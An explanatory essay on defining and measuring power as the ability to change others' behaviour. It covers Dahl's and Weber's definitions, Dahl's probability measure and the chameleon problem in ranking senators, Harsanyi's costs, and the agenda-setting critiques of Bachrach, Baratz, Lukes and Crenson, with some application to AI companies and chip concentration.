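# Power as the Ability to Change Others' Behaviour: Companies, States and AI Systems

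## What does it mean to define power as changing what others do?

Political scientists and sociologists have never settled on one definition of power, but much of their work on power over others starts from one of two. The American political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. A and B may be individuals, offices, companies, governments or states. The German sociologist Max Weber, in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), defined power as the chance of carrying out one's own will despite resistance. The international relations scholar David Baldwin, in *Power and International Relations*, finds that no other definition is as widely accepted as Dahl's, while Andreas Anter, in *Power and Rulership in Max Weber*, calls Weber's the most widely used in the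 world.

### The bystander and the policeman

Dahl based his definition of power on two traffic examples. In the first, a man stands on a street corner and silently commands all the drivers to keep to the right side of the road, and they all do. If he insisted that he had power over them, most people would think him mentally ill. In the second, a policeman stands in the middle of an intersection where most cars ordinarily go straight. He orders them to turn left or right, they turn, and nobody finds it odd to say that he has power over the drivers.

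In both scenes someone issues a command and the drivers act in accordance with it. Without the command, the drivers in one scene would have driven on the right anyway, while those in the other would have gone straight ahead. Philosophers call this kind of comparison, between what happened and what would have happened, a counterfactual, and Dahl's definition depends on it. Compliance alone is therefore poor evidence of power, since a government that bans something nobody wants to do will be perfectly obeyed while showing very little power.

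Dahl added that there must be some connection between A and B, and that A's action must come before B's response. These conditions look obvious, but people still misapply them. Suppose the head of a company's sales department first suggests every policy the president announces, and the top officials comply as soon as they hear each announcement. An observer who considers only what happens from the announcement onward will wrongly conclude that the president runs the company.

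This is a broad notion of power. Dahl used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably, so a bribe or a good argument counts as well as a threat. Power in this sense isn't necessarily bad, since the policeman may be clearing the way for an ambulance. Baldwin also interprets "do" broadly, counting a change in what B believes, wants or expects as a change in B's behaviour. But Dahl limited the definition to relations among human beings because he thought these would be difficult enough to deal with. That restriction makes the definition awkward to apply to software that influences people.

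### Where Weber and Dahl part company

Weber's phrase "despite resistance" can suggest that someone must actually be resisting. Anter quotes a newer translation, "even against resistance", which makes the resistance hypothetical, so A has power if A would still prevail if B objected. Weber's German word *Chance*, translated as "probability" or "chance", makes power a matter of degree, much as "to the extent that" does in Dahl's definition.

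The two definitions agree on easy cases. The man on the street corner has no power by Weber's test either, since he could do nothing about a driver who decided to keep left. The definitions disagree when A changes someone's behaviour in a way A did not intend. One of Dahl's examples is a father who asks his son to stay home on Saturday morning and mow the lawn. The son always responds by going swimming, when he would otherwise have stayed at home. The father has changed what his son does but failed to get his way. Dahl was willing to call this "negative power". By Weber's definition it is not power, because the father cannot carry out his will.

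Dahl admitted that people do not ordinarily describe such a father as powerful. Baldwin's example is harder to dismiss as a curiosity. When the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, raises interest rates, it is usually trying to influence the American economy, but the effects are felt around the world. If foreign firms borrow less as a result, the Federal Reserve has changed their behaviour without meaning to. Weber's definition leaves out such unintended effects. Baldwin keeps the causal idea of power and records separately whether A intended the effect. This approach seems better for companies too, because a firm may change what millions of people do as a by-product of pursuing something else, and it is useful to establish this before arguing about motives.

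Weber also distinguished power from authority, and the distinction matters for firms. By authority he meant roughly the chance that a given group will obey a command and accept that they ought to. A big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has power over them. It has authority in Weber's sense only if it can expect them to obey its orders because they are orders, whatever the content. A company has authority over its staff, but its power over customers and suppliers is mostly of the bank's kind.

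### Power over and power to

Dahl and Weber were both describing power *over* other people. In another, equally old usage, power is power *to*, an actor's ability to do things or bring about outcomes, whether or not anyone else behaves differently. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin pointed out that the English word is related to the French *pouvoir*, to be able. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) places Thomas Hobbes and Hannah Arendt in this tradition. For Hobbes, a person's power was his present means of obtaining some future good, and Arendt thought of power as people's ability to act together. Bertrand Russell's formula, "the ability to produce intended effects", is similar, and the sociologist G. William Domhoff takes it as his starting point in *Basics of Studying Power*.

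In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) applies the distinction between "power to" and "power over" to AI. Image generators give people with little artistic skill the power to produce attractive pictures, and nobody else has to comply with anything. To illustrate power over, Lazar imagines Alice and Bob, who work for competing firms. Alice wants corporate secrets that Bob does not want to share. She might threaten to have his arm broken, which changes his options, or show him evidence that disclosure would benefit society, which changes his beliefs and perhaps his desires. Either way, if Bob hands over the secrets, he has done something he would not otherwise have done.

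Alice could also hack into Bob's computer so that it uploads his emails to a server where she can read them. Lazar counts this as power over Bob too, because it changes his options. On a stricter reading of Dahl, the case is doubtful, because Alice gets what she wants while Bob goes on writing emails just as before. She has shown power to secure an outcome, but not necessarily power over Bob. Anyone who looks only for changes in Bob's behaviour will miss that Alice can now read his emails.

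Theorists disagree about which notion of power is basic. In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Arash Abizadeh (2023) describes two rival conceptions, one that reduces all social power to power over others and one that takes the power to effect outcomes as the core notion. Some writers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treat "power over" as a special case of "power to", namely the ability to impose one's will on other people. Others think the two concepts are too different to combine. For most of history the disagreement had little practical importance, because anyone with large ambitions needed many other people to cooperate. Machines that do the work of soldiers, clerks and engineers make that cooperation less necessary.

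Having power is different from using it, whichever notion of power one prefers. Dahl's definition covers what A can get others to do, whether or not A ever does so. The policeman has power over the next car before he raises his hand, and he keeps it if he lets the car through. The political theorist Steven Lukes, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls power "a potentiality, not an actuality", and one that may never be actualised. John Mearsheimer, a scholar of great-power politics, rejected Dahl's approach because he took it to mean that power exists only while a state is exercising control, so nobody could measure it before the outcome was known. Baldwin replies that this is wrong, and that estimating in advance what a state could get others to do is difficult but not impossible. Still, most of the evidence about what A can do comes from occasions when A did it, and critics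 have long objected that it is easy to overlook power so secure that its holder never has to use it.

### The president and the Senate

Dahl thought that saying only that A has power over B is not very interesting or even accurate. His main illustration was the American president's power over Congress. Nobody doubts that the president has some, but a useful statement has to specify what that power rests on, how the president uses it, what it affects and by how much.

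The *base* of the president's power is the set of resources he can use to influence senators: the right to hand out desirable posts, the constitutional veto, popularity with the voters and personal charm. Dahl described a base as inert because it changes nobody's behaviour until someone uses it. The *means* are what the president does with the base, such as promising a judgeship or threatening a veto. In practice, it is easy to confuse the veto, which is part of the base, with the threat to use it, which is a means.

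*Scope* is the range of the senators' actions that the president can affect, such as passing or killing a bill, holding hearings, or letting a veto stand. A president might change many votes on foreign policy but hardly any on taxes. The *amount* of power, which Dahl wrote as M, is a difference in probabilities. In his invented example, the Senate has a 0.4 chance of voting to raise taxes if the president makes a nationwide television appeal and a 0.1 chance otherwise, so M is 0.3.

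*Domain*, as Baldwin uses the word, means who is subject to A's influence. Here that is the senators, and the group is larger if the president can also influence members of the House or foreign governments. Dahl used the word differently, as a synonym for base. Scope and domain are the two items that people most often leave out, and Baldwin quotes the political scientist Jack Nagel on why both are needed. If power is a kind of causation, then saying "X has power" without saying over whom or in what is as incomplete as saying "X causes".

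The most common mistake is to equate an actor's power with its resources. In an earlier article, *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), Baldwin considered why predictions about power so often fail, with the American defeat in Vietnam as the obvious recent case. A popular explanation was that the United States had the resources to win but used them badly. Baldwin suggested instead that its resources were suited to a different kind of contest, like a great bridge hand in a game of poker. Weapons that deter a nuclear attack may do nothing to win over villagers in a distant country. A resource can even become a liability. For example, a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would guarantee his own defeat. Dahl had already argued that comparing two actors' resources compares their power only so far as it supports inferences about how other people will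 respond.

### Chips, market shares and claims about power

Much writing about AI and power gives figures on the bases of power, such as chips and computing capacity. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, the chip designer NVIDIA accounted for 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, used a single index to measure concentration in every layer of the industry and found that it rises from the models back to the materials and equipment behind them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also finds strong concentration in computing power, data and skills, although competitors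 have repeatedly contested the lead in models.

None of these figures yet describes power over anyone. The chokepoint study discusses a country with a near-monopoly on refining a material that chipmakers need. The near-monopoly is a base of power, and refusing an export licence is a means of using it. The scope might be which chips foreign firms build, or which concessions their governments make, and the domain is the firms and governments that depend on the material. The amount of power depends on what they would have done otherwise, and so on whether they have stockpiles or can find another supplier. A country with an enormous market share may therefore have a large or a modest amount of power over them.

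Figures on resources are still useful evidence of power. Some philosophers call reducing power to resources the "vehicle fallacy", but Keith Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, argues that there is no fallacy if resources are measured relative to what others have, since the power of money depends on how money is distributed. Market share is already a relative measure, so it is better evidence than a count of chips, though it doesn't specify the scope of a company's power. Domhoff similarly treats great wealth as a visible sign that a group has power, not as the power itself.

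The choice of definition has practical consequences. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle requests to shift power, points out that AI developers' own policies forbid assisting the illegitimate concentration of power, and that nobody can apply such a rule without some view of what is being concentrated. For Lazar, concentration depends on how many people A has power over, and on the degree and scope of that power in each case. A regulator who counted a company's data centres could reach a different verdict from one who asked what the company can get its customers to do. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a mathematical model of people who take advice from an AI system, uses the phrase "would not otherwise do" from Dahl's definition as the baseline for measuring the adviser's power.

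Defining power as changing what others do is hard to apply, because nobody observes what they would have done otherwise. Some kinds of power may also leave people's behaviour looking normal. And if AI lets its owners achieve their aims without anyone's cooperation, the ability to change what others do may not be the right thing to watch.

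## How can this kind of power be measured?

Dahl put his measure of the amount of power, M, into a formula, in which x is some particular thing that B might do:

M = P(B does x, given that A acts) − P(B does x, given that A does not act)

The letter M stands for *Macht*, the German word for power.

Dahl also gave the example of a student, Jones, whose professor wants him to read *The Great Transformation* over the holidays. If the professor never mentions the book, the chance that Jones reads it is 0.01. If the professor politely asks him to read it, the chance is still 0.01, so M is 0.01 − 0.01 = 0. If the professor threatens to fail him unless he reads it, the chance rises to 0.99, so M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

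M is zero for the professor's request and close to its maximum for the threat, even though the professor and the student are the same people in both cases. M therefore measures the effect of one act by A on one response by B, not the whole relationship. A single figure for the professor's power over Jones's holiday reading should probably be the largest M among the acts open to the professor, since power is an ability and the professor could make the threat at any time.

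M is 0 when A's act makes no difference to the chance that B does x, and 1 when B always does x if A acts and never does it otherwise. M also depends on how likely B was to do x anyway. If a keener student than Jones already had a 0.95 chance of reading the book, the same threat could raise that chance by at most 0.05, despite being just as frightening. A low M can therefore mean either that A is weak or that B was already likely to do x.

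M can fall as low as −1, as it does for the father whose son always goes swimming when told to mow the lawn. Dahl thought that the Legion of Decency, a Catholic organisation that condemned films, sometimes had this negative power over cinema-goers. In *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964), the political scientist William Riker pointed out that negative power is still useful to anyone who knows about it. A father who wants his son at the swimming pool can order him to mow the lawn, though this presumably works only until the son notices.

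The sign of M also depends on how the researcher defines x. Suppose Congress is more likely to defeat a bill if the president includes it in his legislative programme. If x is "Congress defeats the bill", M is positive, although the president wanted the bill to pass. The formula contains no information about what A wanted, so readers need to know which response the researcher counted.

The formula also does not establish that A acted before B or had any connection with B, so Dahl made these separate conditions. He thought a full record of when each Soviet leader first took a position on various issues would reveal a good deal about who was running the country. Because A must have a connection with B, a researcher can discard many suspected cases of power before calculating anything.

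### Why there is no total

Dahl thought there was no satisfactory way to measure an actor's total power by adding up everything it can get people to do. Two actors may differ in the range of responses they can produce (their scope), in how many people they can affect, and in how much they change the probabilities of those responses, and these three quantities have no common scale.

Dahl compared himself with the New Haven police. He had a probability close to one of getting each of ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town. The police could prevent about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. One possible measure of power multiplies the number of people by the change in probability. This gives Dahl a score of about 10 and, if 200 students park there, gives the police a score of 100. The calculation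 treats sitting an examination and moving a car as equally important responses, which nothing in the definition of power justifies.

Even scope has no natural unit. Dahl imagined that he could get his son to bathe every evening and brush his teeth, while a neighbour could get his own son to serve him breakfast in bed every morning. It would be odd to conclude that Dahl had twice as much power because he controlled two responses. Under a strict rule, A's scope is larger than B's only if A can produce every response that B can and at least one more. This rule avoids that mistake but leaves most pairs of actors unranked. Counting people raises a similar difficulty, since few people would equate influence over 49 undergraduates with influence over 49 senators.

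The change in probability, M, is easier to compare, provided everything else is the same. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that at least two-thirds of the Democratic senators will support federal aid to education. However hard Dahl campaigned, the chance would stay at 0.6. If Lyndon Johnson, then the majority leader, did all he could to support the measure, it might rise to 0.8. Johnson's M is 0.2 and Dahl's is 0. Because the senators and the issue are the same in both cases, we can say that Johnson has more power over these senators on this issue.

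Dahl called such cases "power comparable", but admitted that he could not define the phrase. Whether a tax vote in the House of Commons is comparable to a tax vote in the Senate depends on what the researcher is trying to find out. Dahl used a well-known study of a large Southern city to show what happens when researchers ignore the question of comparability. The study's researcher had asked local leaders which ten people, from a list of forty, they would choose to decide on a project that needed wide support. He inferred a pyramid from their answers, with a few top leaders making the key decisions. Dahl objected that the leaders might have given different names for local taxes, for schools and for bringing a new industry to the city, so the pyramid could have been a product of asking one vague question.

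Dahl's later study of New Haven, *Who Governs?* (1961), examined urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations separately. According to Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited*, the study found that the most influential people differed from one area to another. A single ranking of the city's leaders would have hidden those differences. Anyone who wants to combine several kinds of power over AI into one index faces the same difficulty, because M does not supply the weights.

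### Ranking 34 senators

M should be well suited to comparing senators on similar votes in the same chamber. Dahl described an attempt he made with James March and another colleague to rank 34 US senators by their influence on the Senate's decisions. These were all the senators who had held office continuously from early 1946 to late 1954. The researchers ranked them separately on foreign policy and on tax and economic policy.

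In principle, each senator can do one of three things before a vote: work for the bill, work against it, or do nothing. Let p₁ be the probability that the Senate passes a bill if the senator works for it, p₂ the probability if he works against it, and p₃ the probability if he does nothing. His power when supporting bills is then p₁ − p₃, and his power when opposing them is p₃ − p₂. Adding the two gives a single measure, which Dahl called M*:

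M* = (p₁ − p₃) + (p₃ − p₂) = p₁ − p₂

The "does nothing" term cancels out. M* is 1 for a senator whose side always wins, −1 for one whose side always loses, and 0 if the Senate is equally likely to pass a bill whether he supports or opposes it.

The cancellation was very convenient because nobody keeps a systematic record of what senators do before a vote, and reconstructing one for eight years would have been hopeless. Researchers do have the roll call, the official list of who voted which way, so they treated each senator's recorded vote as a sign of the position he had taken earlier. A recorded vote is always for or against, so roll calls cannot show when a senator did nothing, but M* does not require that information.

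The ranking used a variant of M* that compared senators in pairs, partly so that both members of a pair were judged on the same bills. The 34 senators form 561 possible pairs, of which the researchers tabulated 158 for foreign policy and 206 for tax and economic policy. The comparison ordinarily depends on the bills on which the two senators disagreed. Walter George outranks William Knowland if the Senate was more likely to pass a bill that George favoured and Knowland opposed than one that Knowland favoured and George opposed.

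The results matched what observers already believed, though such agreement is only weak support for a measure. George, whom nearly every experienced observer considered the most powerful man in the Senate, ranked high on both taxes and foreign policy. Harry Byrd, a long-serving member of the Finance Committee, ranked high on taxes and low on foreign policy. Theodore Green, who had spent years on the Foreign Relations Committee, ranked high on foreign policy and low on taxes. Dahl himself explained how the measure could go badly wrong.

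### The chameleon

Suppose a senator takes no position on any bill until the vote, then guesses how the majority will vote and joins it. If he always guesses correctly, the Senate passes every bill he votes for and defeats every bill he votes against. His M* is 1, the highest possible score, although he has influenced nobody. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon, and added that by common sense the Senate would have power over the senator.

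Dahl used the term "satellite" for a special case of the chameleon, a senator who simply follows an influential colleague. Clyde Hoey of North Carolina ranked high in both areas, alongside George. Dahl had no evidence that Hoey simply followed George's lead, but if Hoey had, he would have earned the same rank as George without affecting any vote but his own.

A senator may also be on the winning side because he sincerely agrees with most of his colleagues. *Power and Luck* (2012) examines the work of the political theorist Brian Barry, who defined power as the ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been, in the direction one desires. By that standard this senator is lucky, because he would have got the laws he wants without taking part.

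The error in all these cases comes from the cancellation, which assumes that the same p₃ applies to the bills a senator supports and to those he opposes. But the bills he supports may have been likely to pass without him, and those he opposes may have been bound to fail anyway. Let q₁ be the chance that the bills he supports would have passed without his help, and q₂ the chance that the bills he opposes would have passed without his opposition. His real effect is then (p₁ − q₁) + (q₂ − p₂). That equals M* minus (q₁ − q₂), so M* is too high whenever the bills he supports would have been more likely to pass without his involvement than the bills he opposes. The invented figures below show how large the error can be.

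| Senator | Bills he supports: pass rate | Same bills without him | Bills he opposes: pass rate | Same bills without him | M* | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sincere member of the majority | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Perfect chameleon | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Roll calls show how often bills pass when a legislator supports them, but not how often the same bills would have passed without his support. They therefore cannot distinguish a legislator who persuades others from one who sincerely agrees with the majority. A chameleon, who predicts the majority's position and votes with it, would appear more powerful than either.

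The problem is that "given that" can be read in two ways. A conditional probability is how often B does x on the occasions when A acts. A causal effect is the difference between what B does when A acts and what B would have done on the same occasion if A had not acted. Rain is more likely on days when people carry umbrellas, but carrying umbrellas does not cause rain. Dahl's verbal definition, with its "would not otherwise do", is about causal effects, whereas his notation expresses conditional probabilities. He deliberately avoided the philosophy of causation because he saw no generally accepted answers there. In his example of Jones, the two readings coincide because he stipulated that nothing else relevant in the student's life had changed. They can differ for Senate votes, because much else changes from one bill to the next.

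Dahl thought the conceptual problem was easy to solve. If researchers could observe senators before the vote, they could classify the chameleon as doing nothing and leave him out. This would not exclude the lucky senator, who may make sincere and energetic speeches for bills that were going to pass anyway. Researchers could record who spoke and when, and still not know what would have happened if he had kept quiet.

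### Telling influence from agreement

Economists and political scientists have since confirmed how serious this problem is. Charles Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, asked whether a researcher who observes people's behaviour can tell if the average behaviour of a group influences its members. He called this the reflection problem because it resembles watching a person and their mirror image move together and trying to work out which causes the other to move. He found that the researcher cannot tell without already knowing who belongs to each group, and may not be able to tell even then. Christian Fong (2020), in *Expertise, Networks, and Influence in Congress*, points out that the features of a proposal that attract a legislator's peers may also attract the legislator, regardless of how the peers vote.

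One solution is to randomly assign who acts or who is exposed to whom. In *Is Position-Taking Contagious?*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes two field experiments in a state legislature. He randomly assigned policy briefings on bills, then examined whether a briefing also changed the positions of colleagues in the recipient's network, such as officemates. Because chance determined who received a briefing, similarity between colleagues could not explain the difference.

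In *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (2018), Zelizer reports the results of one experiment in percentage points, so they are differences in probability, like M. When staff gave the briefings, the effect that passed through a colleague was 18 points in the simplest estimate, and about 6 points after adjustment for differences between bills and between legislators. When an advocate gave them, the estimates were about 6 and 4 points, and neither was clearly different from zero. The means mattered here, as they did with Jones. The experiment measured how one legislator's position changed when a colleague learned something, not what legislators could achieve by trying to persuade one another.

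Most members of Iceland's parliament draw lots for their seats at the start of each session, which creates a natural experiment in whether neighbours from different parties influence each other's votes. Lowe and Jo, in *Legislature Integration and Bipartisanship*, used records from 1991 to 2018 and found that members from different parties were only 0.5 to 1 percentage point more likely to vote alike if they sat together. The result was robust only for contested bills, and the effect had disappeared by the following year. Most of the 14 current and former members who answered a survey doubted that neighbours influenced one another at all.

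Members of the same party in the European Parliament sit in alphabetical order. In *Peer Effects in Legislative Voting*, Harmon, Fisman and Kamenica (2019) found that sitting side by side made two members of a party 7 per cent less likely to vote differently. Lowe and Jo express the same result as a difference of 0.6 percentage points. Both figures can be right because party colleagues seldom disagree, so a 7 per cent reduction in disagreement is a small absolute change, about 0.006 on Dahl's scale. Relative changes can sound much more impressive than absolute ones, so it helps to check which kind a study of influence reports.

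The seating studies also don't show who influenced whom. If two neighbours vote alike more often, one may have persuaded the other, or each may have moved a little. Dahl's M was meant to measure A's power over B, which requires knowing the direction of influence. Zelizer's experiments provide that direction because they begin by giving new information to a particular person.

### What influence costs

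Even a perfectly estimated M leaves out opportunity costs, meaning what each side gives up. The economist John Harsanyi (1962) argued in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining* that an adequate measure also has to include them. He defined the *costs* of A's power as what A gives up to acquire or use it, and the *strength* of A's power as what B would lose by refusing.

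Suppose two shop managers each want an employee to work on a Sunday, and each raises the chance from 0.1 to 0.9, so M is 0.8 in both shops. The first manager offers a $300 bonus, which is both what her power costs her and what her employee would lose by refusing. The second hints that she will cut her employee's hours, which would mean $2,000 in lost wages. The hint costs her perhaps $20 in goodwill. By Harsanyi's standards, the second manager has much greater power, because her power is both cheaper and stronger.

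The difference matters if circumstances change. If someone else offers each employee $500 to do another job that Sunday, the one who would lose a $300 bonus has good reason to accept, but the one who would lose $2,000 does not. M was the same for both managers before the offer, so no one could have predicted from it that one of them was about to lose her influence.

Strength also helps measure the professor's power over the keen student, who was almost certain to read the book anyway. The professor's M over that student is tiny, but failing the course would be as bad for the keen student as for Jones, and the threat would remain if the keen student lost interest. Harsanyi's costs measure some of the power that M leaves out when B already wants to comply.

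Jones can do little to his professor, but in many relationships each side can put pressure on the other. An employee, for example, may threaten to resign in the middle of the busy season. Harsanyi used bargaining theory to develop a somewhat different measure of strength for these cases.

Dahl welcomed Harsanyi's amendment. Baldwin notes that an appendix to *Who Governs?* calls the work, which had reached Dahl too late for him to use, potentially "a highly important addition to the analysis of influence". Riker left it out of his comparison of definitions because he thought it did not affect the basic theory. Both reactions are reasonable, because costs do not change what counts as power but do greatly affect who can use it in practice and how long it will last. Including costs does not make it easier to rank actors, since one may have a higher M than a rival but also incur far higher costs.

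### The theorist and the operationalist

Dahl ended his article with an imaginary conversation between a theorist and an operationalist, who thinks that a scientific concept is only as good as the procedure for measuring it. The theorist maintains that M defines power adequately and that, in principle, researchers can use it to rank any set of comparable actors. The operationalist replies that "in principle" hides many difficulties. The necessary data do not exist even for the Senate, and it is hard to think of an institution for which they would. In practice, researchers will use whatever data they can get, so each will measure something slightly different. The operationalist thinks it would be more honest to speak of Power 1, Power 2 and so on, or to give up the word "power" altogether.

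The theorist concedes that researchers may have to use defective measures but rejects the conclusion, because M gives them a standard for identifying the defects. M may also help them invent better methods.

The operationalist was soon proved right about the variety of measures. In *Scale positions and "power" in the senate*, Macrae and Price (1959) reviewed Dahl's work in the same journal and stressed how difficult it was to make power measurable. Baldwin counts six working measures of influence in *Who Governs?* alone. In 1964 Riker compared five formal definitions of power, including Dahl's, and found at least four distinct meanings among them.

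Some of these definitions measure influence over a result rather than over people. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed an index for voting bodies. To calculate it, one lists every order in which the members could join a coalition one at a time, and counts how often each member is the one who turns it into a majority. Riker's example has three voters with 50, 49 and 1 votes, who need 51 to win. The voter with 50 votes is decisive in four of the six possible orders and each of the others in one, so the index gives them two-thirds, one-sixth and one-sixth of the power. The voter with one vote therefore has as much power as the voter with 49. If three voters have equal weight and cannot influence one another at all, the index still gives each of them one-third of the power, while M is zero for every pair.

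Hoey's career shows that the difference matters in practice. Nine senators died during the Congress of 1953–54, and their deaths shifted the balance between the parties. According to Napolio and Grose's *Supplementary Materials for Crossing Over*, Democrats gained a narrow majority on the Senate floor in April 1954 after a Republican died. They used it to send two bills favoured by Republicans back to committee, which effectively killed them. Hoey's death on 12 May ended that majority. Even if he had been like the satellite in Dahl's hypothetical example, with no influence over any colleague, his seat helped determine which party could block bills.

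Riker admitted that he first wanted to abandon the concept of power, but he settled for asking researchers to state what kind of causation they meant. He thought M reflects the kind found in recipes, which give the steps for producing a result but do not list everything the result depends on. M suits a question such as how the president can control Congress, but it will not fully explain why a law passed.

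Later practice supports the theorist's view that the definition should be kept. Without comparing what B did with what B would otherwise have done, nobody could say what is wrong with the chameleon's perfect score. Zelizer's briefings and Iceland's seating lottery come much closer to that comparison than roll calls could, and companies that run digital platforms can make it with millions of users at a time. But the operationalist was right to doubt that the results would ever form a single scale. A 6-point effect on legislators' positions in an American state and a 1-point effect on voting in Iceland concern different people and different responses, and M provides no way to add them together.

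## What kinds of power does the definition miss?

Around 1960, American researchers disagreed about who ran the country's towns. Sociologists usually found a small elite in charge, while political scientists usually found that power was widely spread. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that both groups' approaches had determined their conclusions in advance. They wrote that power has two faces, and that the sociologists saw neither and the political scientists only one. Their main target was Dahl's study of New Haven, but the criticism spread to his definition of power, and scholars now commonly call his view "one-dimensional".

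Some objections to Dahl's definition show only that a kind of power is hard to detect. An objection refutes the definition only if it describes a case that the definition would get wrong even if we knew all the facts.

### Issues that never reach a vote

In the familiar form of power, A takes part in a decision that affects B. Bachrach and Baratz thought that A could also have power by upholding values and procedures that keep certain issues from coming up. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) calls this practice of confining decisions to safe issues "nondecision-making". *Power: A Radical View* (Lukes, 2021; first published 1974) describes their later study of Baltimore, where the mayor and business leaders made appointments and set up task forces to keep the demands of black residents from becoming a political threat.

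Dahl's method in New Haven was likely to miss the power to discourage people from making proposals. For each decision, he recorded who had proposed the winning alternative, who had vetoed other people's proposals and whose proposals had failed, then counted each person's successes. A group would have scored nothing for discouraging a proposal that was never made.

Dahl's definition does cover this case. If B would have campaigned for better housing without the procedures A upheld, A has got B to keep quiet, which B would not otherwise have done. Baldwin argues that the critics confused Dahl's concept with the methods he used to study one city. Bachrach and Baratz never cited the 1957 article that sets out the concept, and they criticised only one of the six working measures in *Who Governs?* Baldwin also finds the label "one-dimensional" quite ironic, because Dahl had explained in the Italian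 edition of a textbook how one might derive some 14,000 types of influence. Lukes later conceded that the 1957 definition covers agenda control, but thought it too broad to guide research. He has a point, because researchers with a broad definition still have to decide where to look, and Dahl looked at issues that had already come up. But that is a fault in his study, and a different study using the same definition could correct it.

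Extending the definition to cover power that keeps things from happening is difficult. The political scientist Nelson Polsby objected that for every event there are infinitely many things that did not happen, and asked which of these non-events a researcher should count. Bachrach and Baratz answered that researchers should look for grievances, including those that people have not managed to bring into politics.

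Their definition of power was narrower than Dahl's. It required A and B to have conflicting values, and B to comply for fear of a penalty. They imagined an armed sentry who orders three men to halt or be shot. The first man stops, but only because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, so they called this authority. The second tries to smash through the gate and the sentry kills him, which they called force. The third wants to die and keeps walking so that the sentry will shoot him. They thought this man had power over the sentry, who shot him for fear of being punished for failing in his duty. By Dahl's definition, the sentry does have power over the first man, provided that the man would otherwise have walked on.

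### Clean air in Gary

A may keep an issue off the agenda without doing anything. In 1937 Carl Friedrich described a "rule of anticipated reactions", by which B predicts how A would respond and adjusts beforehand. Dahl noticed that a citizens' commission in New Haven neither initiated proposals nor vetoed the mayor's, and he took this as a sign that it was virtually powerless. Bachrach and Baratz suggested that the commission might have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would oppose. They also saw that anticipation can lead observers to overestimate someone's power. A president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass will have an excellent record but no power over Congress, like the senator who guesses how the majority will vote.

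Dahl's formula for M does not work for anticipated reactions, because if B adjusts to a silent A, there is no act by A to put into it. Dahl accepted this, and Baldwin reports that in 1976, following the work of his former student Jack Nagel, he revised his definition of influence so that A's preferences, and not only A's acts, could change B's behaviour. A researcher using this version compares what B does, given what A wants, with what B would do if A wanted something else or did not care. The revised version is less suited to effects that A never thought about, such as those of American interest rates on foreign borrowers, so it makes sense to keep the original formula for them.

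The best-known attempt to demonstrate this silent kind of power is Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes describes in detail. Crenson compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, while Gary waited until 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated its economy, and the city had a strong party organisation. East Chicago had several steel companies and no such party organisation when it acted.

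US Steel hardly ever intervened in Gary's debate over air pollution. One campaigner recalled that its executives would nod, agree that pollution was terrible, and do nothing either way. He thought an open fight might have accomplished something. In Crenson's account, the company's reputation for power was enough to keep air pollution from becoming an issue for a long time. When it did become one, largely because of the threat of state or federal action, the company influenced the content of the law without acting. Crenson then examined interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

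East Chicago gives some idea of what Gary might have done without a single dominant company. But the two cities also differed in their party organisations, so US Steel cannot fully explain the thirteen-year gap. Crenson thought that strong parties tended to hold the issue back, because clean air offers few of the specific benefits that party machines seek. The 51-city comparison doesn't fully solve the problem either, since cities where industry has a reputation for power probably also depend on it for jobs.

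The dispute over what Crenson's study shows centres on those jobs. Lukes argues that the people of Gary would surely have preferred not to be poisoned, but he repeatedly adds the assumption that cleaner air would not have meant unemployment. Baldwin replies that this assumption "goes to the heart of the matter". Keith Dowding, quoted in *Power and Luck*, also thinks residents may have feared for their jobs. In his view, Gary had a collective action problem, in which each town would lose by acting alone, and the solution was pollution controls throughout the United States.

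US Steel may have had power over the residents even if they had good reason to fear for their jobs. If they kept quiet because they expected the company to punish the city by moving work elsewhere, they were adjusting to what US Steel might do, which is power in Dahl's revised sense. But if any steelmaker would have had to cut jobs because clean production cost more, the company's wishes made little difference. East Chicago also depended on steel and still acted in 1949, which counts somewhat against the purely economic explanation. The study is reasonable evidence that US Steel delayed pollution control in Gary, but not of how long the delay lasted. Baldwin's objection is stronger against the further claim that the residents' silence was against their interests.

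### Wanting what suits the powerful

Bachrach and Baratz told researchers to presume genuine agreement wherever they found no grievances. Lukes thought this presumption ruled out the most effective kind of power, which prevents grievances by shaping what people believe and want. People may accept a low position because they can imagine no alternative, or because they think it natural or ordained by God. Lukes called this kind of power the third dimension; the first two are winning open conflicts and controlling the agenda.

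Dahl's definition does not exclude A's power to shape what B wants, if "do" is read as broadly as Baldwin and Lukes read it. But it is hard to find out what B would otherwise have wanted. When A and B openly disagree and A prevails, a researcher can safely assume that B would otherwise have done what B was asking for. When they agree, the researcher needs separate evidence of what B would have wanted and of how A changed it.

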